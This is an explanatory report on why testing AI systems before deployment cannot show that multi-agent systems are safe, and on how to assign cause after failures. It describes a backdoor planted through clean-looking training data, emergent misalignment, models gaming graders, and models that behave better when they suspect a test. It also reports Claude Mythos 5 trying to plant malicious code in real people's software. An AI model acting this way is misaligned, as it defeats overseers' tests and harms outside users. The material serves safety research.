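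Even within a single line of work, an improved average can hide new mistakes. If an old model handles 950 of 1,000 routine cases correctly and its replacement handles 970, the new model's 30 failures may all be among the old model's 50, or they may all be cases that the old model got right. If they are all new, staff who have learned where to double-check will check the wrong places. An assessor that learned from the old model's failures would have the same problem until someone collected records of the new model's performance.

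High scores on an index don't guarantee competence at a real job. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index. This was one small organisation judging its own kind of work, so the result may not apply in other settings, such as a control room.

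An operator receives safeguards as well as the trained network. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. With the earlier Fable 5, these safeguards affected test results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one independent tester, Artificial Analysis, saw the system switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on roughly 8 per cent of tasks. For customers who connected their own software to the model, the same safeguard could produce a refusal instead. Hospital laboratories and power-grid security teams work in biology and cybersecurity, so they could find that a more capable model answers fewer of their questions.

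### Dispositions

A model that can do a job may still do something else. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that further training a language model on the narrow task of writing insecure code made it behave badly on questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Here "emergent" refers to the unexpected breadth of the change, and the effect does not require a larger model or interaction between agents.

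Other researchers have produced the same effect with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that risky financial material raised the share of misaligned answers from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama from 0 to about 41 per cent. The researchers then tried to push the network's internal activity back towards honesty. Two versions of this technique reduced the share to 24 and 21 per cent, reversing only part of the damage.

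An operator might well do this kind of narrow training without bad intent, for example to teach a model the firm's own procedures. Most such training presumably causes no trouble, since the experiments used flawed data. But the examples that cause trouble need not look relevant to the behaviour that changes, so an operator who tested only the procedures would miss the change.

The change is partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it is broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. By measuring the network's internal activity on those questions before the narrow training began, they could partly predict which answers would suffer most. The method is promising, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most leading suppliers don't have.

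Kaplan offers some evidence of a trend in dispositions too. Anthropic put four Claude models of increasing strength through the same later stages of training, and an automated audit then scored their misaligned behaviour. The scores fell from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the strongest model was also the best at recognising tests. He also warns that a badly designed reward in even one of Anthropic's thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises can amplify bad behaviour. The next release could therefore behave worse even if models are generally improving.

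### Clean data that completes a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how screening training data for harmful content can fail, even when the screener tests each dataset by training a model on it. The researchers told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained any German. A fresh copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German.

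They then added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or nobody. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. Longer training on the original 5,000 lists did not produce it, and training on 20 times as many of them without the ordinary model's lists produced a rate of at most 4 per cent.

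Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the language model answers in German when a score is close to 1. On a prompt with both the number task and the name Michael, the score is 3a + b, where a is the weight on the task and b is the weight on the name. The task counts three times because it takes up most of the prompt. Michael's lists require only that 3a + b = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, but training favours small ones, which here means a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Ordinary conversation has no number task, so the name alone gives a score of 0.1 and the model answers in English. The clean lists show the task without the name or the trait, which adds the requirement that 3a = 0. Now a must be 0 and b must be 1, so the model answers in German whenever the name appears, even without the task.

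The backdoor is an emergent property of the combined data in the sense that neither dataset produces it alone. Leveson's point that checking each part does not show that the whole is safe therefore applies to training data too. A larger share of suspicious data doesn't always strengthen the backdoor. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at about 59 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were Michael's, and was zero when all of them were.

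German answers are harmless, but the researchers found a weaker version of the effect with misaligned behaviour. They used examples of a model gaming its grading, each with an instruction that asked for this behaviour. Developers sometimes add such instructions to stop the habit from spreading to other situations. After training on these examples alone, about 7 per cent of the model's answers under that instruction were misaligned, much the same as before training. Mixing in clean examples raised the figure to about 16 per cent but did not change the rate under a normal instruction.

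The models were small, and the researchers planted the trigger on purpose. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data closely, because unrelated material did not create the backdoor. The experiments therefore show that such combinations are possible, but not how often they arise by accident in a commercial model. Still, a developer who approves datasets one at a time has no protection against them.

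### What an operator can know before accepting an update

An operator can learn most about how a new model will perform on routine work the operator already does. The operator can run the old and new models on the same stored cases, then count the cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, and the cases that the new one refuses. These counts are more useful than either model's average score, and they require no theory of why the models differ. Each case has to cover the whole task, because a small gain or loss on each step can make a large difference over a hundred steps.

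Published indexes can help an operator decide which models are worth this effort. The supplier can also say whether it changed the underlying model, the later training or only the safeguards. If only the safeguards changed, the operator can concentrate on refusals, but a new underlying model or a new round of reinforcement learning is a reason to repeat every test.

Dispositions are much harder to check from outside. The operator usually has no access to the training data, the rewards or the network's internal activity, and the supplier may not know how they combined. Stored cases come from the past, so they are weak evidence of how the new model will handle emergencies that have not happened yet or interact with other firms' agents. Tests can also only use prompts that somebody thinks of. Any test of Clarke and colleagues' German-speaking model would have missed the problem if no prompt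 included someone called Michael.

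## Can testing before deployment show that the whole system is safe?

Once deployed, a new model works with other software, and often with agents that other firms built and tested. Testing each agent separately cannot show that the combination is safe. Testing the whole combination gives better evidence, but some critical applications require failure rates so low that nobody could run a test long enough to confirm them.

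### Safe agents can form an unsafe pair

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that two agents may be able to do something forbidden together even though neither can do it alone. In Spera's model, each agent has a set of capabilities, and rules state which capabilities lead to others. A set is safe if repeatedly applying the rules never leads to a forbidden capability.

The smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule: u₁ and u₂ together give f, which is forbidden. Neither an agent with only u₁ nor an agent with only u₂ can use the rule, but the two agents together can. In a waterworks, u₁ might be the ability to silence a pump's alarm during maintenance, u₂ the ability to change the pump's speed, and f the ability to run the pump dangerously fast without anyone noticing. Both u₁ and u₂ have legitimate uses, and a test of either agent alone would find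 nothing wrong. If every rule required only one capability, the problem could not arise, because the pair could gain only capabilities that one of the agents could gain alone.

Spera admits that the underlying mathematics is old. Logicians knew of the same effect in rules of this form, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine privileges that look harmless separately. The application to AI agents is new.

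Spera measured how common such joint dependencies are in 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks in which software agents use several tools. In 42.6 per cent of the runs, at least one step needed two or more capabilities at once. These dependencies were ordinary rather than unsafe. In Spera's example, a travel agent needs a customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can find the best combined price. An automated rule identified many of the dependencies, and Spera concedes that it may have counted too many or too few. Even if the true figure were much lower, a safety check would still have to consider combinations of capabilities.

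The theory also suggests how to do that. An engineer can list the smallest unsafe combinations in advance, then reject any team of agents whose joint capabilities include one of them. The list can be very long, though. If a forbidden act has ten requirements and either of two capabilities can meet each one, there are already 1,024 smallest combinations. (Spera classes it as computationally hard even to check whether one combination belongs on the list. That appears to be a mistake, since it is enough to apply the rules to the combination, and then again with each capability removed in turn.)

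A bigger limitation is that the model leaves out quantity and timing. The 120 batteries that destabilised the imaginary grid all have the same capabilities, so under Spera's method the whole group is considered as safe as one battery.

### When safety does carry over

Spera's theorem shows that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, not that they always do. Engineers can use assume-guarantee reasoning, also called contract-based design, to show that a system built from safe parts is itself safe. Each part has a contract that guarantees what it will do as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. If every part meets its contract, and the parts' guarantees ensure that all the assumptions hold, engineers can prove properties of the whole system without testing every combination.

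A line of automated cars can be designed around a contract. Each car relies on the car ahead never braking harder than a certain limit. In return, it must never brake harder than that limit itself, and it must keep a gap long enough to stop in time. If the cars start with safe gaps and all keep the contract, none will hit the one ahead, however long the line is. On a ring road, each car's safety depends on the next, all the way round, so engineers avoid a circular argument by reasoning forwards in time. They show that if every car has kept its contract up to now, none will break it in the next instant.

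Such a proof covers only what the contract mentions. The 22 drivers on the Japanese track could form their jam without breaking this contract. The proof also no longer holds when one of its assumptions fails. A car that hits a fallen tree stops faster than brakes could stop it, so the proof no longer guarantees that the car behind will avoid a crash. For the batteries, a suitable contract would assume that the grid has at most 99 of them, all using fresh readings, so somebody would have to count the batteries and refuse to connect more than 99.

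A contract could make Spera's pair of agents safe too, for example by forbidding one agent to raise the pump's speed while the other has silenced the alarm, but someone has to think of that clause. Spera points out that contract methods check a fixed combination of parts against a property engineers chose beforehand, whereas AI agents may acquire new tools and partners while they run.

The guarantee itself is also hard to establish for AI components. The National Academies ask how an engineer would formally specify that an image contains a car. Mathematical methods can certify that a network resists some narrow classes of disturbance, such as small changes to an image's pixels, but in 2025 they did not scale to large networks, so engineers had to rely on testing. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) favors trusting the AI component as little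 as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards.

### How long would a test have to last?

Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5 per cent chance of running for n hours without a failure. If it does run that long without one, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A single failure raises that bound to about 4.7/n.

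| Claim | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| less than one failure per 1,000 hours | about 4 months |
| less than one failure per million hours | about 340 years |
| less than one failure per billion hours | about 340,000 years |

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, made this argument about safety-critical software in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that someone who knows only that a system has run for n hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another n hours without failing.

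Bloomfield and Rushby describe a requirement like the one in the last row of the table, less than one failure in a billion demands, as typical for computers that control dangerous equipment. Engineers have justified claims of such reliability by combining tests with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works and what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, because developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment and cannot follow its inner workings in detail.

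Running many copies at once shortens the wait. A million simulated copies would need 3,000 hours each, or about four months, to complete three billion hours. The result would apply to the real system only as far as the simulation resembles it. Real copies often share the same conditions, which also limits what testing them can show. Waymo's fleet can accumulate thousands of hours of driving in a day, but if none of those hours includes a widespread power cut, engineers will learn very little from them about what the fleet will do in one.

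Testing for systemic failures means testing the whole system, and there may be only one such system. If a national grid has run for 30 years without a total blackout, that record supports only the conclusion that total blackouts happen less than once every ten years on average.

### Backups that share a weakness

Designers could seemingly avoid the long test by installing two channels, each able to do the job alone, and showing that each fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Each channel would need to handle only about 3,000 test demands without a failure. If the channels fail independently, both will fail together no more than once in a million demands (1,000 × 1,000).

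The calculation is badly wrong if even a few failures have a common cause. Suppose 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fault in a shared power supply or the same mistake in the training data. The common cause then disables both channels in 0.05 × 1/1,000 of demands, or once in 20,000. Independent failures that happen to coincide add almost nothing to this.

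| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail together |
|---|---|
| none | once in 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | once in about 91,000 |
| 5% | once in about 20,000 |
| 20% | once in about 5,000 |

A third channel hardly helps if the common cause disables it too. The 5 per cent is only an illustration. The share could be much higher when one AI model backs up another, because even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The designers could measure the share by giving both channels the same demands and counting joint failures. But to support a claim of one joint failure per million demands, they would need about three million demands without a joint failure, and they had hoped to avoid such a long test.

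### Too many combinations to test

Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 groups of three and 230,300 groups of four. If tests ran continuously, one group at a time for an hour each, the pairs would take under two months, the groups of three a little over two years, and the groups of four 26 years.

This arithmetic overstates the number of tests needed if the agents always work together, because a single run with all fifty contains every pair and every group of three. However, one run covers only one sequence of events. Amazon's two Enactors, for example, had worked side by side without trouble until one ran unusually late.

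Some dangers also appear only in large groups of devices. On the imaginary grid, an engineer could test every group of fifty batteries and never see a disturbance grow. To reveal such a danger, a test has to include about as many devices as the real system will have.

Whether anyone can assemble such a test depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations have agreed on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A hospital that runs all its own agents can test them together in a laboratory. A marketplace could require its members to submit their agents to a joint test. On the open internet, nobody has a list of the agents, and some that an operator's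 system will interact with next month may not exist yet. The report lists the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

### Simulations and stress tests

Where a full-scale simulation is possible, it can reveal failures that no test of a single part could, if it runs for long enough. With 101 devices on the imaginary grid, each step makes a disturbance only 2 per cent larger, so it takes 35 steps to double. An engineer who stopped after five steps might well mistake the growth for noise. The shared preferences in the naming game also took many rounds to form. A simulation would miss both effects if it gave each agent only one turn, or if the agents never learned or the simulated customers never reacted.

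Stress tests are meant to find the point at which a system stops recovering. Testing with only a small surge would have given false reassurance about Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model server, as smaller power cuts did about Waymo's cars. Increasing the stress until the system fails is more informative because it shows how much margin is left.

Pan and colleagues suggest adapting accelerated testing, in which engineers wear a product out quickly to learn how long it will last. For an AI system, that could mean heavier use, deliberately misleading or corrupted inputs, or a harsher operating environment. The results are hard to convert into a failure rate under normal use. Engineers who overheat an electronic component have formulas for estimating its life at room temperature, but nobody has a comparable formula for an agent that fails after reading a hundred misleading documents. For now, accelerated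 tests of AI are better at finding weaknesses than at estimating how often those weaknesses will cause failures.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Testers can measure the risk of some rare failures before they see one happen. A language model usually has some chance of giving a harmful answer to a query even if it refuses on most attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability. For some behaviours, they could calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, without waiting for the harmful answer to appear.

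They found that the probability of the riskiest query in a sample producing a harmful answer grows in a regular way as the sample gets larger. In an invented example, the riskiest of 10 queries produces the harmful answer once in 10⁸ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved while the number of queries has grown a hundredfold. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 100,000 queries will produce the harmful answer once in 10² attempts, and the riskiest of 10 million will do so once in 10. A tester who submitted each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

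Jones and colleagues fit this curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. They tried the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they give the developer false confidence. In tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, the forecasts for the riskiest query were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

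For a developer about to release a model to millions of people, that is far better than counting zero failures in 900 attempts. The margin of error is still wide, and a curve fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, and that nobody will adapt their queries to what has worked before.

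Its use for systemic failures is less clear, because the experiments tested single models answering queries. An engineer could treat each starting condition of a simulated grid as a "query" and extrapolate from the runs that came closest to disaster. This might work for dangers that increase gradually, but it would not reveal that the 101st battery changes the grid's behaviour, because runs with fewer batteries would not get progressively closer to that failure.

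### Conditions that the test did not include

All these calculations assume that the system will face the same conditions in service as in the test. The National Academies give several reasons why this assumption often fails for machine learning. Training and test data may omit some of the conditions in which the system will operate. Engineers often have to simulate rare, dangerous situations, and the simulation differs from reality in ways that affect the network. The mix of cases can also change. A medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital that treats mainly veterans or rural patients, because cases that were rare at the first hospital are common at the second.

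Test scores can also be high for the wrong reason. One system that seemed to tell bears from dogs was relying partly on snow in the background. If snow appears with the same animal in the test pictures as in the training pictures, the score will look excellent.

Designers might add a detector that stops the system when conditions leave the range they tested, but the National Academies warn that a detector that uses machine learning will also make mistakes. It may not recognise a new kind of object as new, because networks tend to represent only the features their training required. In an open environment such as a public road, new things appear even within the range the designers intended.

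The system also changes after testing. According to Pan and colleagues, evidence from tests expires when someone replaces the model, the documents it consults or the tools it uses, and engineers should then retest whatever the change affects. For systemic failures, those effects are hard to identify, because a new tool for one agent may matter most to an agent three steps away. Frequent updates also limit how much operating experience each version accumulates. If a supplier replaces a model every ten weeks, one installation collects about 1,700 hours of experience with each version. Even with no failures, that supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 560 hours. An operator can carry over some confidence from the previous version, but only with an argument about how much has changed.

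### Models that suspect a test

A language model, unlike a valve, may behave differently when it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, the degree to which a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it classifies the situation as a test. A model that recognised every test would cause no difficulty if it behaved the same way outside them.

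In some settings, models now very often recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

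Anthropic's own audit gives a better indication than the 96 per cent of how often the suspicion changed what Mythos 5.2 did. In 43 per cent of the audit's transcripts, investigators who examined the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a definite choice, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or even of whether it made the model look better or worse.

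In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

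By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

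The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added mentioned agent behaviour, so it revealed something about the test's purpose as well as its existence. If models respond to the purpose rather than the existence of a test, the test can make a model look safer than it is when the purpose is obvious, and less safe when the model guesses the purpose wrongly, so an operator can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. Longer testing doesn't help, because 3/n describes the failure rate under test conditions, and a model that behaves differently in service has a different rate there. Adding more agents to the test doesn't help either if they are copies of one model and respond to the same clues.

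Simulated emergencies are probably the hardest tests to disguise, since a model seldom sees half a power grid fail at once outside an exercise. Mistaking a real situation for a test could be worse than recognizing a test. During a test by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that belonged to real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that made the same mistake in a control room might treat a real blackout as a drill.

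Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model states in its reasoning that nothing is real. Hsu and Arnesen's results mean that some of these cases will be false alarms. Investigating a false alarm takes time, but for a critical application that is usually less harmful than dismissing a true one, which may leave the fault in place until the system is in use. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges, as a limit of its assessment, that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

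## Why is it hard to say what caused a systemic failure?

When testing misses a danger and a system fails in use, investigators have to work out what caused the failure. Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. On the imaginary grid, only the joint corrections of the 120 batteries made the small disturbance grow, yet no single battery is a but-for cause. If any one battery were removed, the other 119 would multiply the deviation by −1.38 at each step instead of −1.4, so the disturbance would still grow.

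The answer also depends on how investigators describe the outcome. After ten steps the deviation is 2.9 with 120 batteries and 2.5 with 119. Suppose a protective switch cuts off the area once the deviation passes 2.7. Removing any one battery would delay the blackout from step ten to step eleven, so every battery is a but-for cause of the blackout at step ten, but none is a but-for cause of there being a blackout at all.

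### Causes that were not decisive

Philosophers call this overdetermination, because more factors were present than the outcome needed. The but-for test also fails in cases of preemption, where one factor causes the outcome before another can. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet most people would say her throw broke it. The first driver to brake on the Japanese ring road may have been like Suzy, with another driver about to brake.

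In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles both kinds of case. It concerns actual causes, which are the causes of a particular event, as opposed to general tendencies such as that of smoking to cause cancer. The analyst describes the situation with variables and with equations that determine each variable from others. A factor is an actual cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some contingency, which means after the analyst has changed certain other facts. (Further conditions rule out Billy's throw.)

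To apply this definition to one battery, the analyst imagines that 19 of the others are disconnected. The disturbance still grows with the remaining 101, but it stops growing if the analyst also disconnects the battery in question, leaving 100. Because the battery is decisive under that contingency, it is an actual cause, and so is each of the other 119. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this definition with a test from legal scholarship, which asks whether a factor was a necessary element of a set of factors sufficient for the outcome. The test gives the same answer here, because any 101 batteries are sufficient and removing any one of them makes the set insufficient.

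Halpern's 2015 version is stricter, because the analyst may hold other facts at their actual values but may not change them. If the analyst holds fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and takes away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No similar step makes Billy's throw a cause. Under this version, no single battery is a cause of the growth. Any set of 20 is a cause, because removing all 20 would have stopped the growth and removing fewer would not. Each battery is only part of a cause, and there are about 3 × 10²² such sets of 20. Halpern knows of no way to show that one definition is right, and thinks the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

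Halpern's definitions apply to models without feedback, in which no variable can affect itself. An analyst can fit the grid into such a model by treating the deviation at each step as a separate variable that depends only on earlier ones. Ten steps then involve 1,200 separate battery actions. No single step is to blame either, because pausing every battery for any one step would have reduced the final deviation from 2.9 to 2.1.

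### One-twentieth or one-hundred-and-twentieth?

A list of 120 equal causes doesn't tell anyone how much each battery mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure called the degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + m),

where m is the smallest number of other changes that would make the factor decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter was decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6. For the batteries m is 19, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/20.

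The Shapley value, from game theory, divides an outcome into shares instead. It treats the batteries as joining the grid one at a time in a random order, and gives all the credit for the growth to the battery whose arrival starts it, which is always the 101st. Each battery is equally likely to be 101st, so its average credit is 1/120. With n identical parts, each part's share is always 1/n because, as *MACIE* (2025) explains, the shares add up to the total effect and identical agents receive identical shares.

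| Batteries on the grid | Degree of responsibility of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 1/101 |
| 110 | 1/10 | 1/110 |
| 120 | 1/20 | 1/120 |
| 200 | 1/100 | 1/200 |

The degree of responsibility measures how close the outcome came to depending on one battery. With 101 batteries, any one owner could have prevented the growth by unplugging theirs. With 110, ten owners would have had to unplug. The Shapley value is almost the same in both cases, but it is better for splitting a repair bill because the shares add up to 1, whereas the degrees of responsibility of the 120 batteries add up to 6.

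An operator can read 1/20 as a warning that disconnecting fewer than 20 batteries will not help. Chockler and Halpern suggest a similar use in design. If one component has a high degree of responsibility for the system working properly, the system depends too heavily on it. For a harmful outcome, a low degree is the concern instead, because it means that the failure is robust.

Chockler and Halpern also separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows which one has live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose a battery owner had thought it equally likely that the grid would have 90, 101 or 120 batteries, including the owner's own. The owner's degree of responsibility would be 0,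 1 or 1/20 respectively, so the degree of blame is the average, 0.35, which is seven times the actual degree of responsibility. A court might instead ask what the owner, or more plausibly the manufacturer, should have known.

The most useful repair may be to reduce k, the fraction that each battery corrects, or to stop the batteries from all acting on the same old reading. These numbers don't cover either option because the analyst asked only about batteries. If k is a variable in the model, its value of 0.02 is a but-for cause, since the disturbance would have died away with k at 0.01. The shared timing is a but-for cause too. Halpern uses a forest fire to show how much the choice of variables matters. Lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start the fire, so under the 2015 definition each is only part of a cause. If the analyst adds variables for how the fire started, each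 becomes a cause in its own right. Halpern considers this a strength of the definition, because the variables express what the analyst wants to know. It also means that two competent analysts can apply the same definition to the same accident and disagree.

### When the parts make decisions

Unlike batteries, which follow a fixed rule, people and AI agents choose what to do, usually with incomplete information. Triantafyllou and Singla (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied how to assign responsibility in a standard model of such situations, where several agents act step by step towards a joint outcome, each observes only part of the situation, and chance plays a role. In simulations, different definitions of actual cause led to different assignments of responsibility. The researchers add that a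 sound method must consider whether an agent can manipulate its own degree of responsibility. If an agent could lower its score without making the outcome less likely, scoring it would defeat its purpose. Finding all the actual causes also takes a great deal of computation, so a follow-up paper, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023), uses a search method also found in game-playing programs.

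*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) starts with groups of agents rather than individuals. A group is causally responsible if it could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did, and no smaller group within it could have. It is strategically responsible if it could also have known how to avoid the outcome. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and harm follows if the choices differ. Each agent is then causally responsible for the harm, because switching would have prevented it. Neither is strategically responsible alone, because neither could tell which choice was safe. Only the pair could have guaranteed a match, by sharing information. Many failures between AI agents from different firms may have this form, which is a reason to examine the missing communication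 more than either agent.

Baier and colleagues also reject Halpern's decision to single out Suzy over Billy, because it requires imagining that Billy throws and misses, an outcome no agent chose. They hold the two equally responsible, and compare them to two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment without knowing about each other. Few courts would acquit one assassin because the other's bullet arrived first. The disagreement is partly about what the analysis is for, since an engineer who wants to know how the bottle broke should side with Halpern.

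Researchers have begun to apply such methods to simulations of AI agents. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) used the Shapley value to estimate how much each action by each agent contributed to an extreme event, such as a market crash. They reran the simulation many times, keeping some of the original actions and replacing the rest with "safe" ones. Four agents over five steps take 20 actions, which gives more than a million combinations, but a sample of 1,000 usually came very close to the exact answer. In a simulated economy, most of the risk built up, on average, within roughly the first third of the run for four of the five language models tested. In a simulated financial market, most of it arose shortly before the event.

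Experts had to specify the safe actions, and their choice can affect the result of such an analysis. In the battery example, the alternative to correcting the frequency was to do nothing. If the alternative is instead to correct it half as much, 40 batteries have to change before the growth stops, and each one's degree of responsibility falls from 1/20 to 1/40.

Attribution also depends on which agents are included in the analysis. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) used a method related to the Shapley value to measure how much each of about 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky contributed to a topic's popularity. For one technology topic, the tenth of users with the most followers received 24 per cent of the credit. When the analysis included only 100 highly visible users, as a small study might, accounts from that tenth received 48 per cent. The paper proves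 that no single correction factor can reliably fix such errors unless the outcome is a simple sum of individual contributions, which systemic failures are not. It also cautions that a large share does not prove that the outcome would have been different without the agent.

### The case against "root cause"

Accident investigators rarely calculate any of this. Many of them look for a root cause, a single fault from which the rest followed. *How Complex Systems Fail*, by the physician Richard Cook, calls this "fundamentally wrong". Critical systems have many layers of defence, so a catastrophe requires several small faults at once. Each is necessary, but only the combination is sufficient, and Cook attributes singling one out to a social need for something to blame. Amazon's outage needed an Enactor that ran late, a check that it did not repeat, and a clean-up at exactly the wrong moment. All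 three are but-for causes, so the but-for test gives several causes where a report might name one, though it gives none in the battery example.

Leveson's STAMP model describes accidents as inadequate control, which avoids the search for a first fault. In *The complexity of failure*, Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011) likewise treat performance as an emergent property of interactions and relationships. They observe that people still tend to blame a system's failures on components, including human error, and credit its successes to individual heroes, as they did after an airliner landed safely on the Hudson River in 2009.

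Investigations also have no natural stopping point. An investigator can trace a failure from the Enactor to its programmers, their deadlines, and the managers who set them. The Human Diver's *Stop Rules* describes a 2010 study of 22 investigators from fields including rail, nuclear power and patient safety. The reason they gave most often for ending their analysis was that they could formulate a remedy. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the resulting reports are likely to omit causes that nobody has the authority or money to correct.

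What investigators expect to find also affects which causes they identify. In the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), Erik Hollnagel and Fiona Macleod call this "What You Look For Is What You Find". One of their examples is the Chernobyl explosion. In 1986 an international advisory group put most of the blame on the operators' errors and violations, but by 1992 the same group gave much more weight to the design of the reactor and its control rods.

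Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. Cook describes how hindsight makes the warning signs seem more obvious than they were to the operators, who had to act without knowing what would happen. Investigators then conclude that the operators should have known. Adaptive Capacity Labs objects more broadly to "what if" reasoning, which it says replaces the real system with an imagined one. That objection is fair when a report lists what a pilot ought to have done but never explains why the pilot's actions made sense at the time. It is less persuasive against calculations like those for the batteries, because any claim that one thing caused another implies something about what would have happened otherwise.

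Experts can disagree about what caused a failure even when they have a complete record of a small system. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the steps they thought had caused the failures in 289 recorded runs of AI agents. They differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases, often because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. An analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will find fault with an earlier step than one who would have accepted an attempt to write code. Both can be right, according to the paper.

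### Why people still need an answer

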